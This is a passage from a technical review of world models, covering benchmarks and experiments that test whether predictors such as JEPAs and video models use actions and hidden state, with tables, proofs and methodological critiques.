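| State and consequence of the action | 4.0 / 14.5 | 0 / 0 |
| State, consequence and layout of the screen | 26.0 / 40.5 | 0.5 / 22.5 |
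| Full request, rewritten for each model | 78.5 / 85.5 | 84.0 / 88.5 |

The models did almost as badly in the second row, where the request included the answer, as in the first. Their poor results in the first row may mean that they can't use a state to work out an action's consequences, or just that they ignore extra text in this format. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

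With the full request, Code2World correctly predicted 319 timer branches that it got wrong with the previous request. In 311 of those, the timer outcome itself had been wrong, so the improvement in the last row goes beyond formatting.

On 58 pairs, one recovery model inferred both states correctly and another did not. Code2World got 94.8% of these pairs right with the correct states and none with the others, with the rest of the procedure unchanged. This is further evidence that its output depends on the supplied text, but a program outside the model had worked out how state and action combine.

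The combined system may still be useful. On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, an agent based on GPT-5.4 solved 68 with ordinary Code2World predictions and 70 with recovered states added. An agent based on the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B went from 52 to 55. The smaller agent still solved every task it had solved before, and the three new ones all involved deleting, moving or copying a file, as expected if the file state helped. But two or three extra tasks are too few to estimate the benefit reliably.

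Two additions would make StateAliasBench more informative about how a model uses its state. Each pair has only one action, so the benchmark can't measure the state-action interaction. The clipboard pairs could include typing a letter as a second action, because it has the same result whatever the clipboard contains. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* uses control pairs in which different histories lead to the same hidden state. StateAliasBench lacks these, but it could add pairs that put the same text on the clipboard in different ways.

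### Looking away and coming back

The same problem arises in video models when the camera turns away from an object. The current view no longer shows the object, but the model must still account for it to correctly predict the view when the camera turns back.

*Echo-Memory* compares different kinds of memory in the same video model, with the same training and camera commands. For its main test, the researchers edited a distinctive toy-like object into a scene from a game-like world. The camera turns 45° away and then back, and a vision-language model scores from 0 to 100 how well the object and scene have survived. A distinctive object is useful for the same reason as an unusual clipboard text, because a model is unlikely to produce it by guessing. The study also measures replay quality, which is how closely the video matches real footage along a recorded camera path. Higher is better on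 both measures:

| Memory | Replay quality (PSNR) | Return score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting frame of the current segment only | 10.03 | 12.25 |
| 5 frames | 11.92 | 50.75 |
| 20 frames | 12.54 | 58.63 |
| Compact spatial summary | 13.60 | 6.00 |
| Compact spatial summary, withheld from the generator | 14.66 | 15.50 |
| Recurrent state, updated block by block | 9.59 | 69.00 |

The model with the best replay quality in the table stored a summary but never passed it to the part that makes the video. The recurrent model had the worst replay quality but the best return score. A researcher who chose between these memories by replay quality would pick one that the model doesn't use.

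On a subset of cases, the automatic return scores correlated at 0.96 with human scores. All the models were trained on a single dataset, so the ranking may not hold with other training data. The test also requires only that the object come back unchanged, so it measures memory of what the camera saw rather than the ability to track hidden events.

*Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests hidden events with a benchmark called WRBench. In one example, the video starts with a cat on the bedroom floor, and the prompt says that the cat jumps onto the bed. When the camera turns away and comes back, the cat should be on the bed.

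They made 9,600 videos with 23 models. They first checked whether the object had left the view and returned in recognisable form, because a model that never turns the camera away can't fail such a test. 2,073 videos (22%) passed. A vision-language model then answered yes-or-no questions about the object in these videos. The score is the average probability it gave to the desired answers, so a score of 0.64 doesn't mean that 64% of the videos were right.

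A model could bring the object back without showing it in the right state. Gen3C, which keeps a three-dimensional record of the scene, brought the object back in 73.0% of its videos, more than any other model, but its state score was only 0.640. It scored 0.711 when the event moved an object and 0.559 when the event changed an object in place, such as by folding it. Lu and colleagues explain that a record of where surfaces were can't provide information about a change it doesn't include.

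The larger of two Wan video models produced a usable return in 18.2% of videos, compared with 13.8% for the smaller one, but its state score was lower, at 0.621 compared with 0.657. The two scores come from different sets of returned videos, so the small drop is weak evidence that greater size hurts.

WRBench does not isolate the use of internal state, because the prompt describes the jump. A model could put the cat on the bed by following the text, without keeping track of anything while the camera was away. A stricter version would show the cat starting to jump in one clip and lying down in another, then use the same prompt, camera path and away-facing view for both.

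A failure doesn't show where the state was lost either. *Persistent Computational State* (2026) accepts that video models fail look-away tests and cites similar results from MBench, a benchmark of 14 models. But it argues that blaming the model is an incomplete diagnosis, and a wrong one for an important class of models. It proposes a new runtime, the software that runs the model during a session. If a runtime discards what the model computed, the view on looking back could be just as wrong as if the model had never stored anything.

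### When success requires different memories

If a predictor with no bypass has an excess loss below the Jensen–Shannon bound on a strict pair, its internal state must differ between the branches. Gao and colleagues apply the same reasoning to strict models.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that choose actions. The agent works in several versions of an environment, called domains. The domain stays fixed during an episode and is the only thing the agent can't observe. The agent condenses its history into a memory, then chooses actions using only that memory and its goal.

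The theorem concerns two domains that share an observation $s^\dagger$, and it makes two main assumptions about them for some goal. First, in each domain, every policy close enough to optimal reaches $s^\dagger$ with probability at least $\rho$ at a particular time $t$, which may differ between domains. Second, the two domains have no good actions in common at $s^\dagger$, and in each domain every good action is worth at least $\Delta$ more than any action that isn't good.

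Now suppose the agent's expected total reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in every domain and for every goal, where $\varepsilon$ is small enough for the first assumption to apply. A bad action at $s^\dagger$ costs at least $\Delta$, and discounting reduces this cost by a factor of $\gamma^t$. The agent reaches $s^\dagger$ with probability at least $\rho$, so once there it can choose a bad action with probability at most

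$$\eta = \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t}\,\Delta}$$

In domain A, the agent therefore chooses one of A's good actions with probability at least $1 - \eta_A$. In domain B those actions are bad, so it chooses one of them with probability at most $\eta_B$. Its choice depends only on memory and goal, and the goal is the same, so the difference must come from memory:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{memory in A},\ \text{memory in B}) \;\geq\; 1 - \eta_A - \eta_B$$

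TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For example, if $\gamma = 0.99$, $\Delta = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and the agent always reaches $s^\dagger$ at step 10, then each $\eta$ is about 0.11 and the distance is at least 0.78.

The theorem's assumptions are strong. If one action is good in both domains, an agent can succeed without telling them apart. The theorem also compares the agent with the best policy for each domain, even if that policy works only there. An agent that reaches $s^\dagger$ before it can identify the domain usually can't perform close enough to those policies for the theorem to apply.

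The paper's own experiment uses ForkWorld, where a corridor leads to a fork and the up and down controls are swapped in one of the two domains. An agent without memory reached its goal in 19% of episodes, compared with 75 to 88% for agents with memory. On the first visit to the fork, probes of the agents' internal vectors identified the domain no better than chance, because the corridor gives no clue to it. On later visits, probe accuracy was 97 to 100% for agents with memory and 50% for the agent without.

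The best policy for a known domain passes the fork only once, so the theorem's assumptions apply to the first visit, when no agent can know the domain. The later visits don't test the bound, but they illustrate the idea that successful agents remember the domain.

The theorem doesn't show that the memory contains a model of the environment either, since a single bit that identifies the domain would be enough. A second theorem in the paper shows that next-state probabilities can be approximately decoded from memory, assuming the memory is good enough to estimate the value of every action for a set of extra goals. Each of those values is an average of some function of the next state, so the assumption already supplies most of the predictive information that the theorem recovers. In ForkWorld, a decoder trained on one recurrent agent's memory and action mispredicted the next position at the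 fork 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common position.

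## Three reasons why a gap can be small

A small action gap can have a cause outside the model. Suppose a robot predictor gives almost the same output for a push to the left and a push to the right. Both pushes may have been too weak to move the block, or the block may have moved by less than the camera can resolve. The block may also have moved visibly while the model predicted almost the same result for both pushes. Only this last case is a fault in the model. The remedy is stronger pushes in the first case, a better camera in the second, and different training in the third.

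Subramanian separates these explanations by following a single change of action from the physics to the prediction.

### Following one command through four levels

The simulator contains a soft disc or bar, made of particles, in a two-dimensional box. Each action is four numbers that give the position of an actuator and the force it applies in each direction. Each observation is a grid of 64 by 64 pixels that records the material's density and the two components of its velocity. The models were trained on 1,800 episodes of 16 observations each and tested on 200 more.

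At each of 3,000 test steps, Subramanian forks the simulator and gives one copy the recorded command and the other a command from a different episode. The comparison then takes place at four levels:

| Level | What the experimenter compares | Meaning if the difference disappears here |
|---|---|---|
| Physical state | Particle positions and velocities | The change of action had no effect |
| Image | Pixel values of the two next observations | The observation hid the effect |
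| Target encoding | Vectors for the two next observations | The encoder discarded a visible effect |
| Prediction | The predictor's outputs under the two actions | The predictor ignored the action |

The order in which the three reasons are checked matters because if the two next images are identical, their target encodings are too, and even a perfect model would have an action gap of zero.

### Movements smaller than a pixel

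The commands were very weak. After one step, swapping the command shifted the particles by a median of 0.00075 pixels. In 1,246 of the 3,000 pairs, or 41.5%, the two images were identical although the particles had moved. Another 48.5% differed only in the velocity channels, and 9.9% differed in density.

Waiting longer helped only a little. After three observations, the median displacement was about four times as large, but 32.5% of the image pairs were still identical. After five, 32.7% were identical. The simulator damps movement so strongly that a particle loses about half its velocity between observations.

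An action with a larger physical effect can change fewer images. Reversing the force displaced the particles four times as far as increasing it by half, but it left 52.0% of image pairs identical, compared with 40.4% for the increase. Rounding probably explains this. The images store each velocity component in 256 levels, and one level covers values from about −0.004 to +0.004. Reversing a slow movement can leave it in the same level, while speeding it up can push it into the next. Experimenters therefore need to compare the images themselves, because neither the size of an action nor its physical effect reliably indicates whether the images will differ.

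### The cases where the change was visible

To remove the hidden effects, Subramanian drops the pairs with identical images, ranks the rest by how much their images differ, and keeps the top third. This visibility filter leaves 579 pairs. Here are the medians for two models that differ only in their random seed:

| | Seed 42 | Seed 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in target encoding (millionths) | 413 | 135 |
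| Change in prediction (millionths) | 2.14 | 3.04 |
| Response ratio | 0.0051 | 0.0217 |
| Response ratio after variance normalisation | 0.0027 | 0.0116 |
| Response to a matched state perturbation, divided by response to the action | 190 | 53 |

The response ratio uses squared distances, so ratios of 0.5% and 2% mean that the predictions moved about 7% and 15% as far as they should have. The response is still weak, but much less extreme than it looks from the ratios.

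The filter ensures that the two outcomes look different, but not that the current image contains enough information to predict the difference. The renderer rounds each particle's position to the nearest pixel, so a movement of 0.00075 pixels changes the density image only if a particle was next to a rounding boundary, which the current image doesn't show. Suppose the movement carries a particle across a boundary in 1 of 100 cases. The best prediction averages over all the cases, so it shifts by only 1% of the change that a crossing causes. The filter selects the cases with a crossing, where the response ratio is 0.0001 even for the best possible predictor.

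About 300 of the 3,000 pairs differed in density, so these could make up as much as half of the 579. Velocity rounding can cause the same problem. Part of the missing response may therefore come from partial observability rather than the predictor. A fairer reference would average the true outcomes over many particle arrangements that produce the same current image.

Selecting pairs by how much the actions differ avoids favouring these jumps. In the fifth of pairs with the most different actions, the median changes imply responses of about 24% and 42% of the correct size. This selection can overstate the responses, because it can include pairs with identical images, which lower the median change in the target. The predictors respond too weakly on both selections, but the size of the shortfall depends heavily on the selection.

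### What the two controls rule out

A predictor whose outputs all lie close to their average would have small action gaps even if it used the action as much as anything else. Variance normalisation checks for this by removing differences in overall scale. The predictions varied more than the targets, with variances of 0.510 against 0.272 for one seed and 0.289 against 0.154 for the other. Normalising therefore lowered the response ratios, so overall shrinkage of the predictions cannot explain the small gaps.

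The matched state perturbation tests whether the predictor responds to anything at all. Subramanian keeps the action fixed and adds a random vector $r$ to the encoding $e_t$ of the current image. The length of $r$ equals the distance between the two target encodings $y$ and $y'$:

$$\frac{\lVert q(e_t + r,\, a) - q(e_t,\, a)\rVert^2}{\lVert q(e_t,\, a) - q(e_t,\, a')\rVert^2}, \qquad \lVert r\rVert = \lVert y - y'\rVert$$

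The median of this quotient was 190 for one model and 53 for the other, so the predictor's output clearly does change when its input changes.

These large numbers are less informative than they seem. Multiplying 190 by the response ratio of 0.0051 gives 0.97, and multiplying 53 by 0.0217 gives 1.15, so the perturbation moved the prediction by roughly the perturbation's own length. A predictor that ignored the action and copied its input would do the same and pass this control.

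The random direction is also a problem because the perturbed encoding probably corresponds to no image the model would receive, and the predictor wasn't trained to handle such inputs. By a measure of how evenly variance is spread across dimensions, the target encodings effectively occupy only 4.6 and 2.1 of their 128 dimensions. A random vector has about 96 to 98% of its squared length outside a subspace that small. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common ways of editing a network's internal signals often produce such unnatural states. Some are harmless because the later layers are insensitive to the difference, but others activate pathways that normal inputs don't use. A large response to a random perturbation could come from one of those pathways, so the control shows that the predictor is responsive,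 but not that it uses the state sensibly.

Random directions can also understate sensitivity. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that random directions changed a language model's output less than directions with the same statistics as real internal signals. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026), the most sensitive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least sensitive ones. Subramanian used one fixed random direction, so another direction might have given quite different figures.

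One of Lee and Heimersheim's baselines would make a better control. The experimenter would subtract the encoding of one real image from that of another and scale the result to the required length. Neither image should be the current one, because Lee and Heimersheim found that subtracting the original signal increases the effect by itself.

### When the encoder removes the difference

A JEPA can also lose a visible difference before it reaches the predictor. In *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider two actions that lead to visibly different images. If the encoder maps both images to the same vector, the predictor can output that vector for both actions and have no error. The action gap and the true gap between the encodings are then both zero, so the response ratio is undefined and can't show that the encoder lost the difference.

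This explains little in Subramanian's experiment. For one model, 97.9% of the 1,273 pairs with almost no true gap had identical images. Only about 27 pairs had different images with nearly the same encoding.

Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, traced a model's failures to its encoder. They tested LeWorldModel on SLIM, a benchmark in which a small disc pushes small objects. Random actions changed 0.37% of the image per step, compared with 0.64% in PushT, a standard task with one large block. The model solved 98% of PushT trials but only 3 of 1,200 SLIM trials. The disc was plainly visible in the images, yet a probe of the encodings misplaced it by 163 pixels on average, about the same error as always guessing its average position.

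They then changed the environment and retrained the model. Doubling the radius of the objects barely altered the share of the image that changed, because the disc still rarely moved them. The model failed all 400 trials. Making the objects lighter and the disc larger and faster raised the share to 1.10% and then 1.65%, and the success rate rose to 10% and then 53%. The explanations for a small gap are therefore not independent, since a model may learn to ignore even the changes it can detect if actions change little of the image during training. Subramanian's weak commands may have had the same effect on the predictor, and retraining with stronger commands would test this.

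### Comparing models trained with and without actions

Subramanian also trained four pairs of models. The two models in each pair used the same seed, but only one had an action input. After ten predicted steps, the model without actions had the lower error in two pairs and the higher error in the other two.

All eight models predicted too poorly for their results to show whether actions would help a good model. Their ten-step errors were between 3.7 and 7.2 times the variance of the targets, while always guessing the average target would give an error equal to the variance.

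The error gaps were tiny as well. When a new command began, replacing it raised the one-step error by 0.017%, 0.011% and 0.039% in three models and lowered it by 0.010% in the fourth. For the two models in the table of visible cases, the average one-step error was about 186 and 520 times the median distance between the visible outcomes. Even if these models responded perfectly to the action, their error gaps on those pairs would be only about 0.5% and 0.2%, assuming their other errors stayed the same and were unrelated to the action. The observed gaps are smaller still, but much of the reason they are small is that the models predict poorly in general.

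### A fact that was missing before the encoder

Researchers can make the same mistake about hidden facts as about actions. The simulated objects had three degrees of stiffness, and probes of the predicted encodings identified the right one only 30 to 33% of the time, no better than chance. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the encoder had discarded information about stiffness.

Subramanian therefore trained probes on the data before encoding. Probes trained on single full-resolution images scored 32.5 to 34.0%. Those given the particles' positions, velocities and deformations scored 28.5 to 39.5%, with no consistent success. Both sets of probes distinguished discs from bars perfectly, so they could detect at least one physical property. A small nonlinear probe given the material constants identified the stiffness every time. Under these weak commands, soft and stiff objects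 apparently moved too similarly for the probes to tell them apart.

The evidence from sequences of images is weaker, because some of those probes couldn't even distinguish a disc from a bar. And more capable probes might find stiffness in the particle data. But given this result, we have no grounds for blaming the encoder, because nobody has shown that stiffness can be recovered from its input.

### How far the result extends

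The fork analysis covers two small models, each with about 874,000 trainable parameters, in one two-dimensional simulator, so it can't show that JEPAs in general ignore actions. Wrong actions raised the prediction error in all three released models that Hristov and colleagues tested.

Weak responses seem to occur in much larger models too. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) studies robot video models in which a slight change of movement should decide whether the gripper grasps a cube, misses it or pushes it away. On one real robot, the success rates that a model predicted for control policies had a correlation of 0.47 with the real rates. The correlation rose to 0.79 when training also required the model's videos to respond to small action changes as the recordings did. This improvement suggests that the original model responded poorly to such changes, but without forks the experiment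 can't show where the differences disappeared.

Subramanian's measures also compare only the sizes of responses. Gaggar and colleagues propose an error that includes direction. Let $\Delta = y - y'$ be the true difference between the outcomes and $\hat\Delta = p - p'$ the predicted difference, both converted to physical quantities. Their measure is

$$\frac{\lVert \hat\Delta - \Delta \rVert}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

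The score is 0 for a perfect response, 1 for no response and 2 for a response of the right size in exactly the wrong direction. For encodings, a response of 7% of the correct size must score between 0.93 and 1.07, so we can conclude that the model misses most of the change without knowing the direction of its response.

A planner only needs to rank actions, so the direction of the model's response matters much more than its size. A response of 7% in the right direction might rank the actions correctly, while a large response in the wrong direction would not. In *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) searched near each recorded action for an alternative that gave a lower prediction error for the recorded outcome. In four environments, they found such alternatives that led farther from that outcome when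 executed in the simulator. A planner using those models could still have chosen the wrong action, even though the models' predictions changed with the action.

Strohm and colleagues tested planning, which Subramanian did not. They measured how much predictions varied across 32 random actions, relative to how far the predictions moved from the current encoding. Of 28 trained configurations, all that scored below about 0.05 failed at planning. Above that level, success rates ranged from 1% to 83%.

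## How training decides whether actions change predictions

A model can also ignore an action with a visible effect because it could predict its training data without using the action. Each moment in a recording shows the outcome of only one action. If whoever was in control always took the same action in the same situation, a model can predict every recorded outcome from the situation alone.

### One action per situation

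Suppose a ball sits at position $z$ on a line whose centre is 0, and a push $a$ moves it by exactly $a$. A controller always pushes the ball halfway back to the centre, so $a = -0.5z$, and the recorded next position is always $z + a = 0.5z$. In these recordings $a + 0.5z$ is always zero, so adding any multiple of it to the true rule gives a model that fits just as well:

$$\hat z_{t+1} = z + a + c\,(a + 0.5z)$$

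With $c = 0$ the model is correct. With $c = -1$ it becomes $0.5z$ and ignores the push. With $c = -2$ it becomes $-a$, which gets the direction of every push wrong. For a ball at 2, the recorded push is −1. Here are the three models' predictions for that push and for a push of +1:

| Model | Push −1 | Push +1 | Output gap | Error gap | Sum of error gaps against both true outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
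| Correct | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Ignores the push | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses the push | 1 | −1 | 4 | 4 | −8 |

The ordinary error gap can't be used to detect the model's reversal, because a model that predicts the recorded outcome perfectly has an error gap equal to its output gap. Detecting it requires the true outcome of the push that the controller didn't make.

More recordings from the same controller wouldn't help, because it always gives the same push at the same position. The pushes differ between recordings only because the ball starts in different places.

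The same problem can affect memory. Suppose the agent at the closed door always pushes when it has the key and always waits when it doesn't. The recordings contain only two of the four combinations in the two-by-two design. A model in which any push opens the door fits these recordings as well as the correct model does, and so does a model in which having the key opens the door without a push. Both have a state-action interaction of zero, while the correct interaction is 0.9.

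### How much the actions need to vary

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, study this problem for JEPAs. In their environment the next state is $Az + Ba$ plus noise. If the controller always chooses $a = Kz$, the recordings determine only the combination $A + BK$, which for the ball is $1 + 1 \times (-0.5) = 0.5$. They then let the controller deviate at random:

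$$a = \sqrt{1-\sigma^2}\,Kz + \sigma\eta$$

Here $\eta$ is random noise with a variance of 1 in each direction. In their experiments, the overall spread of actions is the same for every $\sigma$, and $\sigma$ controls only how much the actions vary within a situation.

In principle, any $\sigma$ above zero is enough to determine the effect of actions, but small values determine it poorly. Suppose a model predicts correctly when the controller takes its average action for the situation, but is wrong by $d$ about the effect of each unit of deviation from that average. Recorded actions deviate with a variance of $\sigma^2$, so this mistake adds $d^2\sigma^2$ to the model's squared error on them. On actions that deviate with a variance of 1, it adds $d^2$, which is $1/\sigma^2$ times as much, or 100 times when $\sigma = 0.1$. Zhang and colleagues prove that models with this ratio exist for any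 error on the recorded actions, however small. The result shows how wrong a model with a low training error could be, but training may produce a better one.

They also prove that, under two conditions, any JEPA that reaches the lowest possible loss recovers the true state, up to a rotation or reflection, and correctly predicts the average effect of every action. The first condition is that actions vary in every direction within each situation. The second is that the smallest eigenvalue of $R$ exceeds the square of its largest, where $R$ is the covariance of $Az + Ba$, the predictable part of the next state. This eigenvalue condition makes the true state more predictable than any nonlinear function of it, so the best encoder has to output the true state.

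The theorem assumes linear dynamics, encodings that follow a standard normal distribution, and observations that reveal the full state, so it doesn't cover hidden facts. For a model with an internal state, the actions would presumably have to vary between moments with the same history, since a controller can act on what it remembers.

The experiments used 100,000 recorded steps at each of six values of $\sigma$, with four ways of turning a two-dimensional state into an observation. At $\sigma = 0$, the models predicted the results of the controller's own actions accurately but those of other actions badly. More variation in the controller's actions reduced the error for other actions. It also brought a planner that used the models closer to its goals, and with the most variation the planner missed them by very little.

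### Subtracting two outcomes from the same state

*Two Actions from One State* proves a general version of the ball argument. Adding $c\,(a + 0.5z)$ to the correct model raises its total squared error on the recordings by

$$c^2 \sum_t (a_t + 0.5z_t)^2$$

The bracketed term is the controller's deviation from its usual push. If the controller never deviates, the sum is zero no matter how long the recording is, so the data give no basis for choosing one value of $c$ over another. With several action dimensions, the same holds for each direction in which the controller never deviates.

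Forking a simulator, so that two different actions are run from the same state, removes the problem. Suppose the outcome is $u(s) + Ba$ plus noise, where $u(s)$ is the part that doesn't depend on the action. The outcomes of actions $a$ and $a'$ from the same state then differ by $B(a - a')$ plus noise, because $u(s)$ cancels. A model that learns to match these differences learns $B$ in every direction along which the sampled pairs of actions differ.

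It still needs ordinary training on recorded outcomes, because an error common to both predictions also cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In the paper's example, the true outcomes of two actions are 0 and 1, the goal is 0, and the model predicts −1 and 0. The predicted difference is correct, but a planner would wrongly choose the second action.

### When the swapped action is new to the model

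If the training data don't determine the effect of an action, the action gap measures how the model extrapolates. The gap then depends on which of many equally accurate models training finds, and that may depend on the architecture, the penalties in the loss or the initial weights. A small gap wouldn't show that the model had failed to use information in its data, and a large gap might reflect a good guess or a bad one, as in the reversed ball model.

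A better training method cannot make up for this gap in the data. Suppose two environments produce identical recordings but respond differently to some action. *Two Actions from One State* proves that any method that learns only from those recordings will have, in at least one environment, an expected error of at least half the difference between their responses.

The paper also shows that the benefit of forks can be narrow. The researchers trained a model called Fork-JEPA on forks in a two-room maze, then measured how much of the variation in the true difference between two outcomes could be recovered from the predicted difference. The score is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for always guessing the average. It was about 0.68 when the training forks covered all action directions. When they covered only some directions, it was 0.64 for those directions and 0.10 for the rest. Testing this model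 only on the kind of action pair used in training would have missed most of the problem.

Experimenters can therefore report how well the training data cover each swap. *AnyGoal* estimates how densely the training recordings cover each combination of state and action, and counts a new combination as covered if its density is above that of the sparsest 1% of training examples. Reporting gaps separately for covered and uncovered swaps would show how much of the result comes from extrapolation.

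### Recorded and simulated futures in UWM-JEPA

*UWM-JEPA* makes the effect of training on action use unusually easy to see, because the model's dependence on the action sits in a single matrix. Its internal state $\rho$ is a density matrix, a 16-by-16 array of numbers that physicists use to describe uncertain quantum systems. The model borrows only the mathematics and runs on ordinary computers. To predict one step ahead, it transforms the state by

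$$\rho \;\rightarrow\; U(a)\,\rho\,U(a)^\dagger, \qquad U(a) = e^{-i(H_0 + aH_1)\Delta t}$$

where the action $a$ is a whole number from −2 to 2. The matrix $H_0$ gives the base dynamics and $H_1$ the effect of the action. If $H_1$ is zero, every action leads to the same prediction.

After the model was trained on recorded futures, $H_1$ was about 0.03 times the size of $H_0$. The researchers then instead sampled a new action sequence at each training step, ran the simulator with it from its saved state, and trained the model to match the encoding of the resulting future. The ratio rose to 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.15 across three seeds.

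The predictor can match its target, a recorded future, without using the action only if the history reveals which action comes next, the action hardly changes the target, or the encoder learns to leave out the action's effect. The experiment doesn't show which of these happened. The paper's explanation, that the recorded future already contains the action's effect, is incomplete because the predictor doesn't see that future.

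Training on recorded futures doesn't always have this result, either. LeWorldModel and DINO-WM both learned from recordings, and both predicted worse when given wrong actions in tests by Hristov and colleagues. The ratio of the matrices is also only a rough measure of action use, because adding a multiple of the identity matrix to $H_0$ would change the ratio without changing any prediction.

The swap tests are more direct evidence. The model's prediction was 0.0082 from the encoded alternative future with the correct actions, and 0.0090 to 0.0132 from it (10 to 61% further) with five kinds of altered action sequence. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.0012 to 0.0022, so the smallest difference is uncertain but the largest is clear.

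### How much of the velocity task depends on actions

On the velocity task, a linear classifier reads the sign of the object's hidden velocity five steps ahead from the model's predicted state. Always giving the more common answer would score 53.0%, so the useful comparison is how much of the improvement over 53.0% remains when the actions change:

| Actions supplied | Accuracy | Share of the improvement that remains |
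|---|---|---|
| Correct | 77.0% | 100% |
| None | 73.3% | 85% |
| Shuffled | 68.5% | 65% |
| Wrong | 63.9% | 45% |

About 85% of the improvement remains without any actions, since $(73.3 - 53.0)/(77.0 - 53.0) = 0.85$. The model's 77% accuracy on this task therefore mostly reflects what it remembers about the object's motion. The actions still matter, because wrong ones remove more than half of the improvement.

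The task may not depend much on the actions. The researchers also trained a recurrent network directly to give the sign of the velocity. Its smallest version scored 96.0% with correct actions and 86.7% with wrong ones, so it kept 78% of its improvement under wrong actions. It was far more accurate than UWM-JEPA, but wrong actions lowered its accuracy by less, 9.3 percentage points compared with 13.1.

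### A baseline stuck at 53%

The paper's main comparison is with an LSTM, a standard kind of recurrent network, trained as a JEPA on the same alternative futures. It scored 53.0% under all four conditions because all three trained copies gave the same answer for all 500 test examples, and that answer was correct for 265 of them. The constant score therefore doesn't show that the LSTM ignores actions in particular.

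This is a floor effect: if the classifier always gives the same answer, its accuracy can't fall when the actions change. The LSTM's predicted state might respond to the action, but not enough to cross the classifier's threshold, or it might not respond at all. The test also provides little evidence about what the LSTM's internal state contains.

In the supplementary experiments, one larger LSTM's encoder represented the velocity, but its predictor failed to carry the information forward. A classifier scored 86.7% when it read the encodings of the real future, but when it read the predicted encodings it scored only 47.9% with correct actions and 51.1% with wrong ones. The largest LSTM scored 47.0% in every condition, exactly the share of the less common answer, so it probably gave that answer every time.

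A network trained directly on the task scored 96.0%, so memory capacity doesn't explain the failure. In a separate comparison, probes for hidden velocity worked almost equally well on both kinds of encoder, explaining 0.901 of the variation for UWM-JEPA and 0.894 for the LSTM. In the paper's test of prediction without new observations, the LSTM JEPA also carried information forward well at five steps, the distance it had trained on. Its probe score was only 0.013 lower on predicted encodings than on encodings of the real future, while UWM-JEPA's was 0.091 lower. But at three steps, the LSTM's score dropped by 0.678. The failure on the velocity task therefore seems specific to how those LSTMs were trained, and isn't evidence that recurrent models can't use actions.

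### Expert recordings

Models are often trained on recordings of experts, who tend to act similarly in similar situations. *AnyGoal* points out that a model could reach zero error on the recordings of a perfectly consistent expert by ignoring the action it receives and predicting what follows the expert's usual action.

This shortcut could explain why *AnyGoal* found lower sensitivity where the expert's behaviour was constrained, for example on the approach to the passage between two rooms. The researchers measured sensitivity from changes in LeWorldModel's internal signals and saw this pattern in all four environments.

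But the comparison doesn't include the true effect of each action. Walls near a passage stop some movements, so a correct model should respond less there too. *Two Actions from One State* measured the true effects in a two-room maze and found that they were smaller where walls blocked movement. *AnyGoal* cautions that low sensitivity does not necessarily mean the predictions are wrong.

The paper's planning tests are more informative. The models learned only from experts pushing a T-shaped block to a target, then planned for other goals. Every new task used familiar positions and actions in unfamiliar combinations. One of the models shares LeWorldModel's design but also learns to infer each action from the encodings before and after it. Another has the same kind of predictor but receives the true positions instead of images. These are the percentages of trials in which each model succeeded:

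| Task | LeWorldModel | With action inference | With true positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the block to the target (as in training) | 84.7 | 84.7 | 92.7 |
| Move to a corner without touching the block | 27.3 | 85.3 | 100 |
| Push the block away from the target | 56.7 | 50.7 | 81.3 |
| Lay the block across the target | 46.0 | 32.0 | 70.7 |

LeWorldModel lost most of its ability to avoid the block, although its one-step prediction error was only 42% higher on that task than on the original one. The model with true positions succeeded every time, so the expert recordings contained enough variation for a model to learn how the pusher moves through empty space. Missing action variation therefore can't fully explain LeWorldModel's failure, and its encoder probably contributed.

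The two tasks that require unusual pushes were harder for every model in the table, including the one with true positions. That model's one-step error on the last task was 476 times its very small error on the original task. Learning to infer actions helped with free movement but not with these pushes, whose effect also depends on the block.

### What paired outcomes add

Fork-JEPA starts from LeWorldModel and adds the loss on measured differences from forks. It also adds a "lookback" task, in which the model reconstructs the previous encoding from the next encoding and the action. Separating the two additions matters because lookback uses no alternative actions. Success rates are percentages, and the last row counts only journeys between zones in a small world with four unmarked zones, where the same action has a different effect in each:

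| Task | LeWorldModel | Lookback only | Forks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 86 | 100 | 88 | 100 |
| PushT | 92 | 82 | 94 | 94 |
| Moving a cube | 66 | 72 | 76 | 80 |
| Crossing zones | 35 | 61 | 48 | 68 |

A score of 0 for recovering action effects is no better than guessing the average. The score rose from −0.10 to 0.69 in the two rooms, from 0.08 to 0.30 on PushT and from 0.00 to 0.06 with the cube. These scores don't closely match planning success. In the two rooms, lookback alone brought success to 100%, and forks alone added only two percentage points. With the cube, success rose by 14 points although the score barely changed.

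Forks were an efficient source of data in the world with zones. Collecting 60% more ordinary recordings raised LeWorldModel's planning success from 35% to 38%, while adding 1,024 forks, about 0.5% more interaction, raised it to 48%. Adding forks to lookback also raised planning success from 61% to 68%, even though a probe then identified the zone from the model's encodings less often, in 88.4% of cases instead of 95.4%.

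The benefit depends on executing the alternative actions. The two-room score was 0.69 with measured outcomes and 0.28 with imagined ones. Adding forks raised the score from 0.01 to 0.21 even when LeWorldModel's encoder stayed frozen, so some of the benefit comes from the predictor itself.

### Training directly for action sensitivity

Forks require a simulator or some other way to return to the same state. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-JEPA*, instead use ordinary recordings and train a decoder to recover the action from the change between two encodings. In its one-step form, the loss is

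$$\lVert \hat e_{t+1} - e_{t+1}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert D(e_{t+1} - e_t) - a_t\rVert^2$$

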